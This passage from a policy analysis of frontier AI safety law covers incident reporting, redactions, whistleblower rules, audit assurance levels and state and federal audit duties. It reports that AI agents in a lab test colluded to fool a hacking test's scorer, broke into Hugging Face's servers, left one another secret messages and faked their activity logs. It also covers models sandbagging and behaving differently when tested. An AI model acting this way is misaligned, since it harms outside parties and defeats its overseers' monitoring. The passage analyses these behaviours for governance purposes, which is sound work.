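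Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident as California does, so the result would be the same there. If the definition had applied, the report in New York would have gone to the Department of Financial Services office. In Illinois, the emergency management agency administers the law in consultation with the attorney general, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

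The FRONTIER Act has similar categories but counts loss of control even without injury. The developer would probably have to notify the Under Secretary by nine on Saturday morning, but the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a developer might argue that it could have stopped the test at any time. The EU's code includes cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, so a report would be due by the following Monday if European rules cover an unreleased model in an American laboratory, which is in dispute.

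The incident provisions of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not require the developer to warn the company whose server the agent entered, though other laws or contracts might. The company may therefore have to discover the intrusion itself. In the real case, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible.

If the agent had altered its logs to hide what it was doing, the deception category might apply, but the developer would still have to decide whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. If a foreign intelligence service had stolen the model's weights, California, New York and Illinois would require an incident report only if the theft led to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of the theft itself. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to SB 53 deliberately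 narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. This reduces paperwork for companies, but it means that reports in those categories no longer warn of harm before it happens.

Arnold and Llerena examined the Hugging Face breach in July and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. One reason was that public accounts did not yet show that the agents had tried to hide their activity. A state official, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month the research nonprofit METR reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the deception condition easier to satisfy than it looked at the hearing. The catastrophic risk condition remains the obstacle, and an official can hardly assess it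 without the kind of detail that a report should contain.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass an outside party's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover the example above. Arnold and Llerena prefer a wider trigger that includes unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures. They would let an agency adjust the list over time.

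A wide trigger could overwhelm a small office with trivial notices, since test models misbehave often. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a quick report would interfere with containing an incident, the developer could send a simple notice first and a full report later or on request. This seems the best answer to both problems, because a short notice takes little effort and the agency can ask for more when one looks serious. Agreeing on the trigger may still take years. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law for critical infrastructure, the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable incident.

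### Redactions and whistleblowers

SB 53 lets developers make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. No official approves the redactions, and the redaction clause gives researchers, journalists and customers no way to contest them. The Attorney General could presumably sue over an unnecessary redaction, but would first have to suspect it was unnecessary without seeing the redacted text.

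The FRONTIER Act adds another permitted reason for cuts, the protection of the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". A safety framework mostly describes such mechanisms, so a company could use this reason to remove most of the document. The Under Secretary would still hold the full version and could issue standards for justifying cuts, but outsiders would have no right to challenge them. The law could easily give them one by letting them ask the Under Secretary to compare the two versions and order publication of whatever the developer had no good reason to hide.

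The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* objects that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. Some secrecy is justified, and public reports should leave out the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard. But an attacker probably gains little from learning that a test took place, who ran it and whether the model passed.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has left out of its reports, but SB 53 protects only some of them. It defines "covered employees" as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A contractor, or a network engineer who notices an agent's strange traffic, may fall outside the definition. California's general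 whistleblower law protects employees who report violations, but a company that keeps quiet about an incident too minor for SB 53 violates no reporting duty. The engineer's protection may therefore be weakest for the incidents that the state is least likely to learn about otherwise.

The company must tell covered employees what their rights are and provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that retaliation contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons, according to Mondaq. Covered employees can also sue on their own behalf, the National Law Review notes, whereas only the Attorney General can enforce the reporting duties. New York's law lacks comparable provisions, according to IAPP. Members of the public can send incident reports to California's emergency office, and the FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal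 channel. In both cases, officials must review reports from developers but don't have to review reports from anyone else.

### Whether disclosure improves safety

The case for relying on disclosure depends on the premises that developers have the facts, that publishing those facts lets others check them, and that exposure changes how companies behave.

The first is truer of records than of knowledge. OpenAI had the logs from its tests, yet Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI publicly identified the cause. Agents that tamper with their logs also make the developer's records less reliable. This strengthens the case for OpenAI's proposal for compulsory monitoring, because a duty to report discoveries achieves little if the company doesn't monitor its systems.

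Publication helped outsiders examine the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena describe how researchers, including employees of rival developers, analysed the public facts and found that they did not show how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, or how long detection took. An incident report under SB 53 need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Even if published, a report that short would have answered few of the researchers' questions. Outsiders can use a document to spot contradictions and compare companies, but they usually need access to the model or the records to test whether it is true.

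Restaurant hygiene grades were long the standard example for the third premise. Los Angeles began making restaurants display inspection grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie estimated in 2003 that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. In 2019 Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the case with better data, and the result did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across Southern California before the grades were introduced, and neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. Restaurant grades are also a favourable case for disclosure, since an inspector awards them on a common scale and a customer can walk away, whereas AI developers write their own reports in their own formats.

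The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, offers more direct evidence. It gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, covering how it builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the fall does not measure how much any one company changed. It does suggest that public scoring alone doesn't produce steady improvement. Most of the large frontier companies scored near the middle, and the researchers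 suggested that this lets them avoid embarrassment while they have little reason to lead. Because the third edition appeared just before SB 53 took effect, it can serve only as a baseline for the law.

The index measures openness, and an open company may still be careless. Public exposure has at least changed what companies ask of legislators. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and called for a stronger SB 53 only after the Hugging Face breach. Published documents cannot show whether its laboratory practice improved as much.

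Disclosure is also justified for a reason that doesn't depend on shaming anyone: legislators need evidence before they can write sensible rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The need for evidence is the strongest argument for the state laws, provided that the evidence reaches people who can use it.

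### California's first year

SB 53 takes its "trust but verify" approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends this as a way to act before the evidence is complete without locking in poor rules.

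So far, SB 53 has relied more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law has no systematic means of checking compliance and would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the text of the statute supports its argument. Even the Carnegie report, which calls the law a critical first step, concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the matter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California emergency office.

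Anthropic announced its framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before the law took effect, in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (Anthropic, 2025). TensorFeed, an anonymously written site and therefore a weak source, reports that OpenAI published a statutory framework in May 2026 and that leading developers now keep such documents separate from their voluntary safety policies. If that is right, a company can put its ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, which it can revise freely, and its most cautious wording in the document that the state enforces. The ban on misleading statements would still limit how much the two could differ.

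Ziosi and her co-authors list the choices California still has to make as it implements the law, including how specific the frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports. At the August hearing, seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reports. She did not accuse any company of a breach.

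Even less information is available about incidents. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach or the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed afterwards. The first official summary of incident reports is due in January 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals and similar information. Because there are so few frontier developers, the state may have to remove most of the useful detail to avoid identifying companies. A total of zero would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that models were safe, that the definitions were narrow or that developers did not report incidents.

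On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that would expand incident reporting and let the state set baseline standards, with independent testing throughout a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Most of the recommendations would need legislation.

Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach comes from OpenAI's account and from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI voluntarily let in. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May.

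## What a safety audit checks and how much assurance it gives

An audit can provide the checks that California's law leaves out. A qualified outsider examines a company's activities, records and technology, then tells others whether the company's statements are true or whether it meets a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers, which requires that auditors see non-public information. Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that already assess developers, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have some interest in a large market for audits.

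People use the word "audit" for three kinds of work. A model test measures what a model can do or tends to do. A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

### A weak framework, perfectly followed

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days to query the model and set it five tasks, mainly to find out how much it might speed up AI research. This was a test of the model, and METR noted that it did not verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess the model's alignment.

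A compliance auditor looks for proof, such as test logs and dated approvals, that staff kept the developer's promises. Suppose a framework requires staff to put 100 biology questions to every new model and to withhold any model that answers more than 80 correctly. A new model answers 62 correctly, so staff file the result and the company releases the model. The auditor finds the log, confirms that the released model is the one staff tested, and passes the company.

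An adequacy assessor repeats the test with a search tool and more time, and the model answers 91. The assessor also asks why the limit is 80 and finds that nobody wrote down a reason. The company fails, although its staff broke no rule. Under a law that requires only a compliance audit, as Illinois' will from 2028, the company would get a clean report.

METR has assessed the adequacy of Anthropic's risk reports several times. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey, and METR (2026) objected to its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

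A developer may also pose little risk and still have misapplied its own rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But it also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which an auditor reporting only the level of risk would have left out.

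One objection to adequacy assessment is that nobody has settled what "safe enough" means. Ajeya Cotra of METR makes a version of it in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), where she worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She argues that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Brundage and colleagues concede that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist. They would assemble some from regulations, industry practice and companies' own commitments, with experts filling the gaps.

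That will take years, but an assessor can judge an argument weak without a general standard of safety, as METR did in May. Certifying that a developer is safe is much harder, and Cotra's objection is a strong argument against anyone offering to do it now.

### Why the whole company is in scope

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a part as if it represented the whole. The auditor may examine the flagship product while staff use a more capable research model with wider permissions. The company may loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for instance when a model refuses a harmful request in a chat but completes it as a series of innocent-looking steps inside an agent. A thief who copies the model's weights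 can also run the model without the safeguards that protect the public service.

About 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face breach were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An auditor who examined only OpenAI's products would not have tested that model.

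Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to cover a company's models and surrounding software, its computing hardware, and its governance, including who may approve a release and whether staff cut corners. The risks in scope are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. This scope is broader than the catastrophic risks covered by the American laws. An oversight body short of auditors could reasonably drop the social harms from a frontier audit and still examine the whole company.

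### Four levels of assurance

Auditors in other industries state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that AI auditors can do the same. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Rough cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents; key staff |
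| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Some view of the models' internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; past incidents; records of decisions; staff from several departments |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Full view of all models and training data; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware samples and short-notice inspections |

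At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, read the documents the company gives them and interview a few people. They can detect capabilities that standard tests reveal and obvious discrepancies between the company's policies and its documents. For most other things, they rely on what the company tells them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, which is much weaker than concluding that it can't.

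AAL-2 auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get, and compare written policy with what staff describe. This exposes sloppy work and cherry-picked results in the areas they sample, but not a secret training run, because the auditors still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

AAL-3 drops most of that assumption. Auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them, and use compute accounting, which means comparing the work the company's chips could have done with the work its records explain. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips. Over a 30-day month they provide 72 million chip-hours, and the records explain 66 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the missing 6 million chip-hours amount to

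6 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations

One month's gap would be more than twice the computing that DeepSeek's V3 used, as estimated by the earlier rule of thumb, and a year of such gaps would exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶. Idle or broken chips might explain the whole gap, so the auditor would also need maintenance records. AAL-3 can uncover most concealment, but a company could still defeat it by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

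At AAL-4, several independent teams assume that the company will cheat if it can. They inspect sites unannounced, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. A company should be able to evade the audit only by methods that even well-funded audit designers did not foresee. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

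The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January it forecast that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of 2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The paper's survey of outside assessment as of December 2025 found that most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. Assessments were one-off, mostly covered models rather than company practices, and took place under confidential contracts that differed between developers. Some developers' system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. The paper counts METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal critique, written answers and interviews with key employees.

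### What each kind of access lets an auditor conclude

An auditor who can only query a finished product tests the model and its filters together. Testing with the filters off shows what the model would do if they failed. Either test can prove that the model has a capability, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

Rare misbehaviour is harder still to exclude. If an auditor runs an agent 1,000 times and it never breaks out of its test environment, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the auditor would have about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no break-outs, and a developer that launched 20,000 such agents could expect about 60. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face breach.

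This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use, which the Transluce experiment described earlier gives reason to doubt. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised who was asking, but newer ones no longer do. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," he told Krywko. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would sample the model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that sampling everyday use doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. An auditor needs both tests and samples of everyday use, and should treat good behaviour in tests alone as weak evidence.

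Auditors with access to the weights and other internals can run further checks. They can train the model slightly on a task it has failed, and if the skill appears almost at once, the earlier failure is probably weak evidence of what the model can do. They can also look inside the model for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Training records can show whether the developer trained the model on the auditor's test questions, or rewarded it for behaviour the developer now wants to prevent.

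Staff can explain what the records leave out. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and says auditors "need access to people, primarily". Employees must also feel safe talking to auditors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, an auditor at OpenAI should expect guarded answers. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should, like financial auditors, draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason.

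Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it calls both incidents near-misses. An auditor holding a frontier model's weights would attract more capable attackers.

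The usual remedy is to keep the material on the company's premises and have the auditor work there. But this makes the auditor's work easier for the company to watch, and Brundage and colleagues say the company should not be able to observe or influence the tests. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip where each side can run code without revealing its secrets to the other, might solve both problems. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried them, though only on small systems not in commercial use. For now, on-site work seems the right compromise for model weights, but ordinary records rarely need that much protection.

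### METR's six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best-documented example of outsiders examining a serious AI incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They and the company agreed on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions.

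OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning), which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample could easily miss agents that had joined the discussion without attacking anyone. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. To verify for themselves that the data were nearly complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

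The investigators found that the attack grew out of a joint effort to fool the automated scorer of a hacking test. Many of the agents had received unintentionally impossible tasks. The agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions. The fakes that the investigators found were small trials, but they could not rule out having missed better ones.

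The team had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. It could not read them all, so it gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR says it could not rule out that the assistants had lied. The investigators also could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves.

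The investigation does not fit neatly into any assurance level. The team had raw reasoning and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers, which is more than many AAL-1 auditors would get, but it had only days to work. Its account of how the agents cooperated deserves considerable confidence. The investigation cannot show whether OpenAI is now safe, because safeguards and repairs were out of scope. According to The Decoder, METR itself had argued in July that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the planned fixes would work, a process that could take weeks or months.

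### The embedded evaluators

Amodei's September promise, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would match, was meant to replace such short visits with a standing presence. METR and Redwood had already tried a small version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, using OpenAI's devices that stayed in the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the company received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws the evaluators found in its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

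Anthropic has since gone further, naming Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

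In a separate project that began before the embedding, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October and used staff interviews and data on training, computing and unreleased models. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The project came closer to AAL-2 in time and access than the Hugging Face investigation did, but it addressed one question and not the company's safety as a whole.

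METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. "We redacted a lot," Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. That is a serious reason, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, which is what Cotra warned against. A government body with the right to read the unredacted version could check that judgement without publishing the details.

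Full access did not remove the uncertainty either. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. The benchmark index behind the main estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

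OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are specific enough for an outsider to refute, which partly answers Cotra's complaint.

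The terms at OpenAI are tighter than at Anthropic. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues, correctly on the published terms, that access to selected resources falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

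### Keeping up with new models

Audits often come out after the company has trained newer models. METR published its review of Anthropic's models as of 15 July on 5 November, 113 days later. By then Anthropic had finished training two more, one in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic didn't publish its own risk report until August, so METR was not responsible for the whole delay.

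Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent review for things that change faster. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Each training run, release or incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor filters, settings and the behaviour of the publicly available service. Auditors would specify the model version and safeguards that each conclusion covers, and the conclusion would lapse when these changed materially.

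Embedding evaluators in the company should make this easier, because they can learn of a change before release. METR's study of research speed included unreleased models and appeared a week after the work ended. But there is no agreed definition of a material change, and developers change their systems so often that a strict rule would invalidate every audit within days. Auditors could begin with changes that are easy to recognise, such as a new model, a new tool or the removal of a filter, and add subtler ones as they learn which affect risk.

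## Legal duties to be audited

METR, Redwood Research and Apollo examine frontier developers with the developers' permission, so a company can refuse the next review or agree only to a narrower one. A legal duty to be audited removes that choice. The statute has to specify which developers need an audit and how often, what the auditor checks them against, who sees the report, and what happens to a company that does not hire an auditor.

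Laws about auditors set rules for who may sell audits or use an official title, much as states license accountants. They affect a developer only if it chooses to buy an audit. In 2026 Illinois required developers to be audited, while California regulated auditors.

### Illinois' yearly audit

Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the audits start later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the statute requires a large developer to retain an independent third party for a yearly audit from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company whose yearly revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and need an auditor from 1 April. That is the date for hiring the auditor, so the first findings could come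 months later.

Summaries of the law differ on what the auditor checks. Skadden describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, plus an assessment of the company's internal controls. A fact sheet from Carahsoft, a technology reseller, describes an audit of compliance with the developer's own framework. If a company reported a critical safety incident a week after Illinois's 72-hour deadline, an auditor checking compliance with the Act would record a breach, but one checking compliance with the framework might not, unless the framework repeated the deadline. The wider audit would also cover the framework, because the Act obliges developers to comply with it (DLA Piper, 2026), but neither audit would assess whether the framework is good enough.

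Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, so a first fine might cost a company less than the audit. The embarrassment of a lawsuit probably matters more than the fine to a company of this size.

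### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Registered auditors must list the California laws they audit under, describe their procedures and keep their reports for ten years. Each report must state the limits of the audit and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the Attorney General.

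A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 would probably fall outside this definition, because they measured the model and made no finding about legal compliance. An audit required by Illinois law but carried out in San Francisco might also fall outside it, if "state law" means California law. Much of today's outside testing could therefore continue without registration.

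SB 813 is voluntary for both developers and auditors. An auditor that shows expertise in assessing AI risks can apply to the state for designation as an IVO, and must then report every year on its methods, governance and relevant funding. The law gives developers one reason to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This incentive is weak until judges decide how much weight to give an audit.

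On 18 September Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two deadlines for opening the auditor registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. In the order, Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November on placing IVOs inside frontier companies and having them verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. A developer can currently obey both California laws without hiring an auditor, but if the legislature made such verification compulsory, California would have a duty like Illinois' or a stricter one.

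Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs), and the study could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act requires no independent audit, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms.

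The EU's code of practice asks signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test models that carry systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. A developer may skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search for a qualified evaluator, such as a public call open for 20 business days, found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The evaluators do not audit the company. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

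Under the AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and may fine a provider that refuses access. The Act does not require regular audits of these models, whereas the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Whether anyone inspects a frontier developer therefore depends on the Commission's priorities and staff.

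### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

The pending federal bill would require a yearly compliance audit of every large developer and a continuing adequacy assessment of the very large ones.

Under the July text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, a company must retain a compliance auditor within a year of enactment or 90 days after it qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its framework, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report, which also describes the audit's methods and names everyone who worked on it.

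The deadline for hiring the first auditor is the same as the deadline for publishing the framework, so a company that did both on the last day would give the auditor no record of compliance to examine. Requiring the first audit to cover at least six months under the framework would fix this.

The company may restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. For an IVO, these restrictions must be reasonable and narrowly tailored. The bill doesn't extend this protection to compliance auditors, although an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare a thousand test logs with a policy.

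### One assessment cycle

The bill would require a very large developer to retain a federally licensed IVO to judge its framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards, including for models the developer uses only in-house. The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months.

| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The IVO sends its full report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time |
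| 15 March | 14 | The company's deadline for telling the IVO how it has carried out, or will carry out, the recommended corrections |
| 22 March | 21 | The IVO's deadline for giving the company a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 31 March | 30 | The company's deadline for sending the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the opinion, and for publishing a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report |
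| 1 September | 184 | Latest date for the next IVO report |

The best feature of this cycle is that the company and the government receive the findings at the same time, on day 0. Once the IVO has finished writing, the company can't negotiate the findings down before the government sees them. But the IVO first sends its opinion on the company's response only to the company, which can hold it for nine days before passing it on. The public may never see that opinion, because the bill requires publication of the assessment report but not the post-assessment report. Readers could learn that the IVO recommended better protection for model weights without learning that it considered the company's answer inadequate.

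The assessment clauses require the company to describe what it will do about the recommendations, but don't directly require it to follow them. The Under Secretary must write regulations on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and how strongly the cycle binds the company would depend largely on those regulations.

Developers can train and release several models in six months, so the bill also requires supplemental reports. An IVO must file one within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that the corrections it recommended would no longer be enough, or that something the company told the government is no longer accurate. If the IVO reached such a conclusion on 10 May, its report would be due by 17 May, the company's plan by 24 May and the IVO's opinion on the plan by 31 May. The company would have to send its response and the opinion to the Under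 Secretary by 7 June.

The bill doesn't require anyone to publish a supplemental report. In this example, a customer could keep relying on a favourable March report that the IVO had withdrawn in May, and might not find out until the company published the next assessment, as late as 1 October. Even a one-line public notice that an earlier finding no longer held would prevent this without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

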